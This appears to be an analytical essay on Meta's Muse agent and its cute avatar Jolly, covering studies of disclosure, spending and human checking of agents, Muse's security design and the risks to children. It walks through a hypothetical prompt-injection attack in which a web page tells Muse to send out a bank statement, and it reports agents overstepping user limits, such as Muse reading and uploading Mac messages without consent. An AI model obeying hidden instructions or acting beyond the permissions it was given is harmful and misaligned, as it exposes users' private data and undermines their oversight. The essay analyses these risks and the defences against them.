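What people say about trust is an unreliable guide to what they do, and they can lose money or privacy through what they do. Victoria Song distrusted Meta but shared more with its agent anyway. Someone who rates an agent as trustworthy can still read every order before approving it. Researchers have studied sharing, spending and checking separately, often with slot machines or pictures of puppies instead of AI agents.

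### What people tell a chatbot

A chatbot's way of talking seems to affect what people reveal more than its looks do. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, Chen, Li and Ham (2024) tested chatbots that looked more or less human and wrote in either a humanlike or a mechanical style. People said they would disclose more to a chatbot with the humanlike style, and they were also more willing to disclose when a chatbot's looks and style matched. A furry avatar that wrote in a mechanical style might therefore get people to reveal less than its looks would suggest.

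*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment that measured what people actually shared, rather than what they said they would share. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions for extracting personal information, and told them the purpose only afterwards. Some chatbots used a direct strategy, some appealed to benefits for the user, and "reciprocal" ones offered empathy and emotional support and told relatable stories about other people. According to King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, the reciprocal chatbots were the most effective, and people had little awareness of the privacy risks.

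The researchers changed how ordinary language models conversed but didn't change how they looked. The result is about what a company could do, and it doesn't show that Muse does anything similar. But it suggests that critics who want to know whether Muse encourages oversharing should look at its messages before its avatar.

Playfulness may also make people less careful. In Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns*, lead researcher Jiaqi Agnes Bao says that a conversation with a lot of back-and-forth can be so engaging that people forget to be vigilant about what they share. An avatar that changes its costume could plausibly add to the fun, but so could a good joke from an agent with no avatar.

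Even a label can change how much people tell a chatbot. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language and had no face or body. They disclosed more to the one the researchers had introduced as human. The study was very small. Muse's users also know they are talking to software, so a character would have to influence them despite that knowledge.

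All these experiments are about what people say in conversation. They don't show whether a character makes people more willing to give an agent access to their inbox, which can reveal more than anything they type in a chat.

### A smiling ice-cream scoop

Two kinds of cuteness may have opposite effects on spending. Baby schema suggests weakness and vulnerability, which tends to make adults protective. Whimsical cuteness suggests fun and playfulness, as Schnurr (2019) explains. A cheese grater shaped like a grinning hedgehog, for example, is whimsical but doesn't make people feel protective.

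Nenkov and Scott (2014), in *So Cute I Could Eat It Up*, found that whimsically cute products make people more indulgent. In a taste test on a university campus, people served themselves ice cream with either a plain scoop or one that looked like a smiling woman. Those with the cute scoop took about 30% more, according to *Different Kinds of Cuteness Affect Us in Different Ways* (2016), a summary of the research. Cuteness that made people think of babies did not have this effect.

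Jolly has both kinds of cuteness. Its big eyes and plump body come from baby schema, while its tracksuit and headphones are whimsical. It is therefore unclear from the research whether Jolly would make people spend more, and the answer might change with the costume.

Taking an extra spoonful of ice cream is also a much smaller decision than most purchases, and people often ask Muse for something they already want. Cuteness could influence them more when Muse suggests something they hadn't thought of, or when they are choosing between sensible shoes and expensive ones. It would probably matter less when they are ordering printer ink.

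In later research, Scott and Nenkov explored whether reminders, particularly of the consumer's responsibilities, could curb this indulgence. An approval step is a good place for such a reminder. Next to the total for a new jacket, for example, Muse could show how much the user has already spent on clothes that month.

### A slot machine with a face

Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine*, tested whether a humanlike appearance changes how risky something seems. They thought the answer would depend on whether people felt powerful, because someone used to giving orders might expect to get their way with a humanlike machine, while someone used to taking orders might expect to lose to it.

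Sixty-one students wrote about a time when they had power over someone else, or when someone had power over them. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, they imagined being in a casino and looked at a picture of a slot machine. Three small red rectangles on the machine formed either two eyes and a mouth or a single bar, and the two versions were otherwise identical. The table shows how willing the students were to play, on a scale from 1 to 7.

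| What the student had written about | Machine with a face | Machine without a face |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.13 | 2.27 |
| Lacking power | 2.71 | 3.71 |

The face attracted students who felt powerful and put off students who felt powerless. These reactions largely cancelled out, so the face had no significant effect on the group as a whole. The students' estimates of risk followed the same pattern, though the differences were smaller. Those who felt powerless thought the machine with a face was riskier than the one without (5.41 versus 4.81). Those who felt powerful thought it was less risky (4.53 versus 5.02), but that difference was not statistically significant.

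Kim and McGill found a similar pattern with skin cancer. They gave 84 students the same facts about the disease, either in ordinary medical language or with the cancer described as a crime family whose members attack people. Students who felt powerful thought they had more control over the cancer when it was described as human (4.56 versus 3.71 out of 7), while students who felt powerless thought they had less (3.75 versus 4.37).

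Muse users have some power over their agent. They choose its name, change its appearance and give it orders, and Jolly's small, soft look makes it seem unthreatening. If Kim and McGill are right, this could make Muse seem less risky than the same software with a plain icon. Lacey and Caudwell similarly claimed that the apparent weakness of home robots let owners feel in charge. But someone who feels that technology companies always get their way might think of Meta when they see the avatar and become more cautious.

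In experiments led by Paolo Riva of the University of Milano-Bicocca, students played online slot machines for at least one spin and could continue for as long as they liked. Some had read that an algorithm determined the payouts, while others had read that the machine itself could decide what happened to them. The British Psychological Society reports that people squandered more when they thought of the machine as an intentional adversary.

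This complicates the argument about Jolly, because people are unlikely to have been fond of a machine they saw as an adversary. Thinking of it as having intentions seems to have been enough to change what they did with their money. If the same is true of agents, replacing Jolly with a stern butler would not remove the effect.

### Puppies, tweezers and careful hands

Some of the best-known experiments on cuteness found that it makes people more careful, which counts against the claim that it simply lowers their guard. Sherman, Haidt and Coan published the first in 2009. *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks* describes the task as using tweezers to remove small pieces from holes without touching the edges. People did better after looking at pictures of puppies and kittens than after pictures of grown dogs and cats.

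In *The Power of Kawaii* (*kawaii* is Japanese for "cute"), Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues (2012) extended this with three experiments. In the first, 48 university students did a similar dexterity test before and after looking at pictures. Another group searched for targets by eye, a task that needed no dexterity.

| Pictures | Improvement in dexterity | Improvement in visual search |
|---|---|---|
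| Puppies and kittens | 43.9% | 15.7% |
| Grown dogs and cats | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Pleasant food | Not tested | 1.2% |

Food is pleasant too, so a good mood alone does not seem to explain the improvement. The third experiment used large letters made up of small ones, a standard test of whether people attend to the whole or its parts. Nittono and colleagues concluded that cute pictures narrow people's attention.

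A narrower focus could help someone checking an order notice that the shoes are a size too small, but it could also make them less likely to ask why the agent is buying shoes when they asked it to find a cobbler.

The effect may not extend to computers. *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks* found no improvement in tests where people responded to a screen as quickly as they could. An approval step also happens on a screen and doesn't require a steady hand. But reading an order is slower and more deliberate than a reaction-time test, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

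People probably used the tweezers more carefully because the puppies and kittens had made them feel protective. That kind of care keeps people from harming something cute. To protect themselves from an agent's mistakes, people have to suspect that it might be wrong and check its work, so a cute avatar could make them gentler and more attentive without making them suspicious enough to check.

Suppose a man's AI agent appears as a small furry creature and shows him an email it has written to his sister. If he feels protective towards it, he may be more careful and read the email attentively. He may also be reluctant to reject the email, or may soften his criticism so much that the agent misunderstands it. The experiments with puppies can't show which tendency would be stronger, because they didn't test how people review work.

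People seem to feel protective towards cute machines. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, had 156 people rate the cuteness of 251 robots and the emotions the robots aroused, and another 152 rate how much each robot made them want to take care of it. Cuter robots aroused more positive emotions and a stronger wish to care for them. Perugia and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this wish to manipulate people. They also cite a study in which cuteness increased people's initial interest in a robot but not their acceptance of it, which depended on how useful they thought it was.

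### How often people check an agent's work

Some of the best information on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who started using them before most people. The studies below show how much people check agents, and therefore how much checking a character could discourage. None of them compares an agent with a mascot to one without.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. A better test of care is whether users notice a dangerous command.

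Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was announcing an automated check that would replace most permission requests. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, whose Codex pet is the pelican on a bicycle, agreed that people can't be expected to stay alert through constant requests, but noted that the check still missed 11%. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

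People did better in other studies, perhaps because they had more reason to expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, a far higher share than anyone would meet at work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed code that an agent had already written.

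| Study | What people had to catch | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a long session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden faults in code that had passed basic checks | 39% |
| Wauters | Frequent threats in a timed game | About two thirds |

In Wauters's game, 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but many of them did so partly by refusing safe commands. Fewer than 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A user who refuses everything is safe but gets no use from the agent, so a good measure of checking has to count both the threats people approve and the safe commands they refuse.

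Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to studying what happens when an agent makes a plausible mistake. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code contained a hidden fault, and in another two it contained a fault that caused a visible failure. People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were usable results. When they missed one, they were highly confident in the code 79% of the time.

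People who delegated to agents more often were no better at finding the faults. Skill in the work did help, as the proportion rose from about 17% among beginner Python programmers to 57% among advanced ones. Few Muse users need to program, but the same could apply to other errands. Someone who travels often may spot an impossible flight connection even if they know little about agents.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden fault came right after a visible one, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they fit with earlier interviews for the same study, in which one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

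Interface design can also raise confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An avatar could likewise make users feel well informed without improving their decisions, so a survey showing that users are satisfied would be poor evidence that the avatar helps them supervise the agent.

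### What changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked, rather than from growing trust.

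But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, people also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, though they interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. People seem to check more when they have something meaningful to judge, such as a plan or finished work, than when the agent asks about a single command.

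This is encouraging for Muse, because most people can judge an order for shoes more easily than a line of code. The habit of stepping in later is less encouraging. A programmer can watch an agent work and undo its changes, but Muse often works after its user has closed the app, and an email can't be undone once someone has read it. In Anthropic's sample of actions by a wide range of agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but the proportion could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends messages and buys things.

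Approval rates also leave out decisions that users never see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". An AI reviewer had apparently approved it. A character can't influence a decision like that, because software makes it. If more companies automate approvals, characters may matter less at the approval step and more when people first choose what to connect.

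### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could test whether cuteness changes behaviour by giving three groups the same agent, presented with a cute avatar, a plain icon or only text, and comparing what people let it do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar experiment on disclosure, in which 178 people talked to a chatbot represented by a stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a filled circle. For an agent, adding a fourth group with a character that isn't cute, such as a butler, would help researchers tell whether any effect came from cuteness or from having a character at all.

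Everything else would have to stay the same, including the agent's name, writing style and progress information. If the avatar waved when the agent needed approval, the icon would have to flash.

The participants would use the agent for a month to handle errands with a real budget, and would keep whatever money was left. The researchers would measure three things:

- **Permissions granted.** The agent would ask for access that an errand needs, such as a calendar for booking a dentist, and sometimes for access that it doesn't need, such as the user's photos. The researchers would record the answer without opening the photos.
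- **Errors caught.** Some planted errors would be visible in the approval request, such as the wrong shoe size. Others would appear only if the user opened an email or compared prices. The researchers would also count correct work that people rejected.
- **Money lost.** This would include bad purchases and also refunds that people missed because they refused a sound suggestion.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which proposes a related study of how people delegate, suggests two further features. People should be able to do part of a task themselves or take it back from the agent, so that delegating is a real choice. They should also see beforehand how the agent performed on similar tasks. The researchers could use this performance record to tell half of each group that the agent is very reliable and the other half that it often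 makes mistakes, and have the agent behave accordingly. If a cute avatar led people to give the agent more access, and by the same amount in both halves, it would be making them more trusting without making them better at judging how much to trust the agent.

The three views of Jolly predict different results for the cute avatar compared with the plain icon.

| Measure | Useful interface | Lowers people's guard | Only publicity |
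|---|---|---|---|
| Needed permissions | More | More | No change |
| Unneeded permissions | No change | More | No change |
| Errors caught | The same or more | Fewer | No change |
| Money lost | The same or less | More | No change |

Suppose people with the plain icon catch 40% of the planted errors, about the rate for hidden faults in the programming study. With one error per person, this study would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. Planting several errors per person would reduce this number, but too many would make everyone more watchful, as Wauters's game probably did.

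The researchers should also ask people beforehand how powerful they feel, since Kim and McGill's two groups reacted in opposite ways. Afterwards, they should ask how cute people found the avatar, because some may adore Jolly and others may find it irritating. Fox and Ziv (2022), in *The effects of viewing cute images*, took a similar precaution by testing dog owners separately from other people before showing them puppies.

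A month would be long enough to see whether the avatar still mattered after people got used to it. If people with the cute avatar granted more permissions in the first week but checked as carefully as people without it by the fourth week, that would strengthen the case for regular reminders of what an agent can access.

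## How much trust Muse has earned

Even if an experiment showed that a cute avatar makes people give Muse more access, critics would still have to show that those people were making a mistake. That depends on how well Muse protects what they share and how often it gets errands right. Meta has explained its protections in some detail, and security researchers have spent three months looking for flaws in them. There is much less evidence about how often Muse gets errands right.

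### How Muse would resist a hidden instruction

Muse can make mistakes on its own, and people can also trick it. Language models follow instructions wherever they find them, and they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from those in an email or on a web page. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that has access to it, reads text written by strangers and can send information out. An agent that answers its user's email meets all three conditions.

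Suppose a woman asks Muse to compare plumbers, and one plumber's website contains hidden instructions for AI agents to send the site her latest bank statement. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes several protections against this kind of attack. Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse.

1. Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection, so the model may simply ignore the text.
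2. A second set of AI models inspects what goes into and comes out of the main one, and may recognise the text as an attack.
3. If the text fools Muse anyway, Muse tries to send the statement. The request has to pass through Sentinel, a separate agent on the same machine that controls everything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel can allow the request, block it or ask the user.
4. If Sentinel asks, the woman sees that Muse wants to send her bank statement to a plumber, and with luck she refuses.

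Sheasha says his team assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. This is sensible, because no one knows how to make a language model immune to hidden instructions. He admits that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though he expects fewer of them and less harm from each.

Several checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each missed one attack in ten and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. If attacks that got past one check usually got past the others, the figure could be closer to one in ten. The first two checks on Muse are both AI models reading the same text, so they may miss some of the same attacks.

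According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel also looks for an existing policy that authorises an action. The more a user has authorised in advance, the less often Sentinel needs to pause for approval. A user who grants broad permissions in the first week because they like their avatar therefore weakens a security check as well as avoiding some interruptions.

### What each protection leaves open

| Protection | What it guards against | What it leaves to Meta or the user |
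|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | Another user's agent reaching this user's data | Meta runs the machine |
| Sentinel | A tricked agent sending data out | Meta runs Sentinel, and a user can approve a bad request |
| Hidden passwords | Muse revealing a password | Muse can still act inside the account |
| One-time card number | A shop or a thief reusing the card | The user may approve the wrong purchase |
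| Approval step | Emails and purchases the user doesn't want | The user has to notice mistakes |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that researchers report | Others may find a flaw and keep it secret |

Each virtual machine has two parts. Muse works in an inner area with its own files and a restricted network connection, while the safety software and the user's passwords are kept outside it. An attacker who took over the whole inner area would still not control the rest of the machine. This separation makes sense because Meta expects Muse to read untrusted text all day.

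Muse can use a password without seeing it, even one that the user types into Muse's browser, so a web page can't trick Muse into revealing it. But if an attacker could steer Muse while it was signed in to an email account, the attacker wouldn't need the password, and Sentinel and the approval step would have to prevent the harm.

The one-time card comes with Link's purchase protections, which Meta says cover lost and damaged items, price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. These protections make buying the wrong shoes a much smaller problem, but they can't undo an email that Muse sends by mistake.

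Muse also keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, which helps users find mistakes afterwards if they read it. Users can change how often Muse asks for approval, so some may be much better protected than others.

Meta offers bug bounties of up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection attack that affects a single user. Rewards this large give skilled outsiders a reason to test Meta's claims. The reward for prompt injection also suggests that Meta doesn't consider that problem solved.

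### What depends on Meta keeping its word

Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) calls the architecture careful, but points out that Meta's own software, Sentinel, checks Meta's agent on Meta's server, and that Meta writes the record of what happened. It concludes that every guarantee depends on Meta enforcing it against itself. This is slightly overstated, because Stripe provides the one-time cards and the bounty pays outsiders to look for flaws, but it is true of the promises that matter most to people who distrust the company.

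The first of these is that Meta's staff won't look at users' data. Meta has promised a later version of the virtual machine that "not even Meta can access", which implies that it can access the present one. Today, keeping employees out of users' inboxes depends on Meta's internal rules and how strictly it enforces them. Sheasha says that Muse also sends limited data off the machine to run the AI model and to monitor how the system is working.

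Users may opt out of training too late, because they have presumably already contributed whatever they typed before finding the setting. They also can't check whether Meta is keeping its promise to keep their conversations away from its advertising systems, and the company could change its policy once people rely on the agent.

Meta has promised a version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Staff would see only scrambled data, so their promise not to look would matter much less. At the September launch, Meta said this version would come later in the year. It appears not to have arrived by early December, so people in Britain and the European Union have been joining Muse without it.

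Even when it arrives, users will have reason to wait for an outside audit. The security company Trail of Bits examined a comparable system that Meta built for WhatsApp, which processes messages inside sealed areas of a computer chip so that Meta can't read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined this protection. Meta fixed them all, which reflects well on its willingness to be checked. The audit also shows that a system designed to keep Meta out can fail to do so until someone examines it closely.

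Encrypting Muse's memory with a user-held key would not make its work more accurate, and Muse could still make mistakes such as sending a landlord the wrong date.

It also wouldn't give other people a say. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) raises concerns about the friends, relatives and contacts who appear in Muse's memory. For example, a man who has never installed Muse may be in his sister's agent as the brother with the nut allergy who has just got divorced. She chose to share this and can tell Muse to forget it, but he has no settings page and no avatar asked for his permission.

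### Meta's privacy record

Meta's history affects how far people can trust its promises. In 2011, it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about privacy. Bailo and Nicholls recall that in 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from up to 87 million Facebook users for political profiling. The Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Meta in 2019. That year, the public also learned that Meta had been storing some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems.

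The password case is the most relevant of these, because Meta is asking Muse users to trust it with more passwords. Muse keeps them in a separate store, the kind of precaution Meta lacked then. Meta's bad record doesn't show that the new design is faulty, but it is a reason to give less credit to promises that only Meta can verify, such as the one about advertising, and more weight to protections that outsiders have tested.

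### What security researchers have found

Meta found some of the most serious flaws itself. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one could have let a malicious user break out of Muse's virtual machine and reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The problem was escalated to Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it.

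Koebler cites an internal post in which three Meta executives wrote that the work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after people had started connecting their accounts. An anonymous source at Meta called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers believed a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

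The executives' post is good evidence of a rush. The prediction of a breach rests on one person's account of what colleagues think, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual. Still, the flaw was in the barrier between Muse and everything else, and most of Sheasha's other protections depend on that barrier.

On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on someone's Mac could use the flaw to take control of their agent (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Wardle demonstrated this by locating a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day.

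Muse made the harm from malicious software worse, because it connected the infected computer to a phone and potentially to many other accounts. Meta could fairly say that the computer was already compromised and that Muse did not let the attacker in. Wardle advised people not to install Muse, according to ABC News.

Four days later, another flaw was in the news, which a researcher had reported through the bug bounty. It could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports that Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning is honest and easy to add, but it relies on users being careful, and it competes for their attention with an avatar that may make them less so.

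The latest finding appeared on 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

An agent with no reported flaws is not necessarily more secure than Muse. Researchers look hardest at popular products whose makers pay well for reports of flaws, and an agent that nobody has examined may be worse. These reports describe what attackers could have done, not thefts from users, but they do show that Muse's isolation was still changing when millions of people were downloading it. Meta has continued to revise its technology. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers its newer models for agents, so findings from September may not hold for Muse next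 spring.

### Mistakes that needed no attacker

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* retells one man's account of asking Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He said Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left angry and without it, because Muse had not told the seller anyone was coming.

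No one had tricked the agent. It had permission to deal with buyers, and a buyer eventually needs an address, but it misjudged when to give the address and whom to tell. Software that checks whether Muse is allowed to message a buyer won't necessarily detect that a particular message is a bad idea. An approval step could have caught the problem, but only if Muse had shown the man the message and he had read it.

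More seriously, a technology columnist at Inc. reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without his explicit permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) adds that the app uploaded their contents to Meta's cloud, even when the user had told it not to.

If that is right, it counts more heavily against Muse than the keyboard does. An agent can misjudge a sale and still stay within the limits its user set. People who give Muse only a little access are relying on those limits, and being careful about what they approve can't help them if the agent reads something without asking. The report concerns one journalist's computer, so it can't show how common the problem was, but it reflects badly on a product whose users are supposed to decide exactly how much it sees.

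Human contractors have also made some of Muse's phone calls. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a trial in which Meta turned on "human agent calls" for half of its employees and let them opt out. A trained person placed the call and dealt with the business. Some employees warned that sensitive information could accidentally reach call-centre workers.

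Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that staff feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive". He said the trial would help Meta design privacy protections, and that the company would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures", which he did not specify.

Human callers could make Muse more reliable, since a person may well handle a difficult call better than software does. But users may not realise that a person is calling for them. Meta's privacy promises cover isolated machines and hidden passwords, not human callers. A user who pictures a furry avatar phoning the clinic may mention things they would not tell a call centre. Meta's earlier assistant, M, which it tested in Facebook Messenger from 2015, also relied on people. Human trainers helped run it, and Meta never automated more than about 30% of its work before closing it in 2018.

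### When extra trust pays

Calibrated trust sounds like a matter of attitude, but a simple calculation shows how much money can depend on it. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a correct errand saves the user $5 and an error that nobody catches costs $200. An error that the user catches costs nothing, and for now checking takes no time. If *r* is the share of errands the agent gets right and *c* is the share of errors the user catches, the average result of an errand in dollars is

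5*r* − 200(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

An agent that is 96% reliable gets 96 of every 100 errands right, which saves the user $480. If the user checks nothing, the four it gets wrong cost $800, for a net loss of $320, or $3.20 per errand.

| Agent's reliability | Errors the user catches | Average result per errand |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | −$3.20 |
| 96% | 40% | $0.00 |
| 96% | 80% | +$3.20 |
| 99% | None | +$2.95 |
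| 99% | 80% | +$4.55 |

The user of the agent in the first row would be better off without it, even though it is right 24 times out of 25, which would seem excellent to most people. The agent breaks even if the user catches 40% of its errors, and is worth having if the user catches 80%. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught almost exactly 40% of hidden faults.

Now suppose the user gives the agent ten errands a month and catches 80% of its errors. A cute avatar makes the agent more appealing, so the user gives it twenty. The result depends on whether the avatar also makes the user less careful.

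| Agent's reliability | Plain icon, 10 errands, 80% caught | Avatar, 20 errands, 80% caught | Avatar, 20 errands, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | +$32.00 | +$64.00 | −$32.00 |
| 99% | +$45.50 | +$91.00 | +$67.00 |

Jolly's defenders describe the middle column of results, where people use a helpful tool more and supervise it as well as before. Critics describe the last column, where people supervise it less carefully. The critics are right about the less reliable agent, because the avatar turns a monthly gain of $32 into a $32 loss. But with the more reliable agent, a careless user still ends up $21.50 better off than with the plain icon, though a careful user would do even better. Evidence about the avatar alone can't tell us how reliable the agent is.

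Nobody outside Meta appears to have measured how often Muse gets errands right, and a user's own experience is a slow way to find out. An agent that is 96% reliable has a 44% chance of completing twenty errands in a row without a mistake. If the user in this example never checks the agent's work, they need one that is right more than about 97.6% of the time. They would have to see about 122 correct errands in a row to be reasonably confident of that, and most people will have become less careful long before then.

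An agent needs less trust when its mistakes are cheap. If a wrong grocery order costs only $20, the agent needs to be right just 80% of the time, and an agent with that success rate would complete twenty orders in a row only about once in 90 attempts. Twenty correct orders are therefore enough to justify relaxing about groceries, though not about emails, where one mistake could do far more harm. Link's free returns also lower the trust needed, because they reduce the cost of a bad purchase.

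Checking also takes time. If reading an order carefully takes a minute that the user values at 50 cents, it is well worth doing with either agent in the tables, since catching 80% of errors adds $6.40 an errand at 96% reliability and $1.60 at 99%. At 99.9% it adds only 16 cents, less than the minute is worth. Users would then have good reason to check very little, and an avatar that helped them relax would benefit them.

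Security flaws should be counted separately, because they can cost people money however carefully they read each order. If a breach that costs a user $5,000 has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 a year. Someone who gives the 99% reliable agent ten errands a month and checks them well gains $546 a year, far more than that loss. At one errand a month, the gain is about $55, and the expected loss cancels almost all of it. A person who installed Muse because Jolly was funny, connected an inbox and then forgot about it gains nothing, but still has an expected loss of $50 a year until they disconnect the inbox.

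## Children, and the law on manipulative design

Meta limits Muse to people aged 18 and over. An adult who installs it because Jolly is funny can later decide whether the agent is worth keeping, but a ten-year-old who likes Jolly isn't supposed to use it. Meta nevertheless describes Muse as "Built for Everyone" in the title of its launch announcement, and the mascot looks like a soft toy.

Critics say that Jolly attracts children to a product for adults and that it manipulates the adults. Laws that protect children often depend on whom a product attracts, while laws on manipulation depend on how a design affects people's decisions. Jolly could therefore comply with one kind of law and violate the other.

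### The objections from children's groups

Sataua reported Fairplay's objection to child-friendly characters like Jolly, which the group made in a statement on 30 September. Its executive director, Josh Golin, had made a similar argument the previous December, when Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters on Sora, OpenAI's video platform. In Fairplay's *Disney Betrays Kids with OpenAI Deal, Child Advocacy Group Says* (2025), he complained that OpenAI claimed to prohibit children from using Sora while luring them there with characters they loved. An age limit in the terms of service does little good if the advertising attracts children.

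The argument is weaker for Jolly than for Mickey Mouse, because no child had heard of Jolly before September and Meta has to rely on the character's looks. Il Post writes that Jolly and the Dots seem designed to please children, and Dellinger says Jolly looks like a Labubu doll that Meta changed just enough to avoid a copyright lawsuit. But baby schema also appeals to adults, and Labubu dolls have been very popular with them. Jolly's looks are therefore poor evidence that Meta was aiming at children, though they are better evidence that children will notice the billboards.

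In November, AI experts and children's safety campaigners warned in TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* that Muse and its keychain device, Muse Charm, create severe risks for children and teenagers. Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for adults, but according to the article it looks more like a "customizable toy". The article's main concern is the combination of a cuddly design with microphones and recording.

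Muse can also behave much less innocently than Jolly looks. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, reports that when an adult performer tested Muse's limits, it engaged in sexually explicit role-play as a thinly fictionalised version of that performer. A parent who judged Muse by Jolly would not expect this, so the age limit has to protect children from sexual content as well as unwise purchases.

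### Muse Charm

Meta began taking US orders for Muse Charm at the start of December. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026) describes a pocket-sized device with two cameras, microphones and a screen about two inches across, which mainly displays the user's avatar.

The Charm makes an avatar more like a toy, since a child can hold it. The title of Tom's Guide's *'Surveillance Tamagotchi'* comes from readers' reactions to the device. The White Hatter's *Meta's New AI "Muse Charm"* (2026), written for parents, advises them to consider privacy, emotional attachment and whether a child is ready to carry an AI companion everywhere.

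The Charm's owner has to press a button on its side to wake the agent, so constant eavesdropping is less of a worry than TechRadar's description of the microphones as always on suggests. The device can still record meetings, and TechSpot notes that Meta hasn't said how long it keeps the audio. A parent who records a work call at home may also record a child who has never used Muse.

Setting up a Charm requires a phone with the Muse app, which should stop a child from activating one alone. The Charm then works without the phone, so a parent could set it up and give it to a child. It has a fingerprint sensor, which could stop children from using it if Meta required a fingerprint for every conversation. Purchases need the user's approval, but a child could talk to the agent for hours without buying anything.

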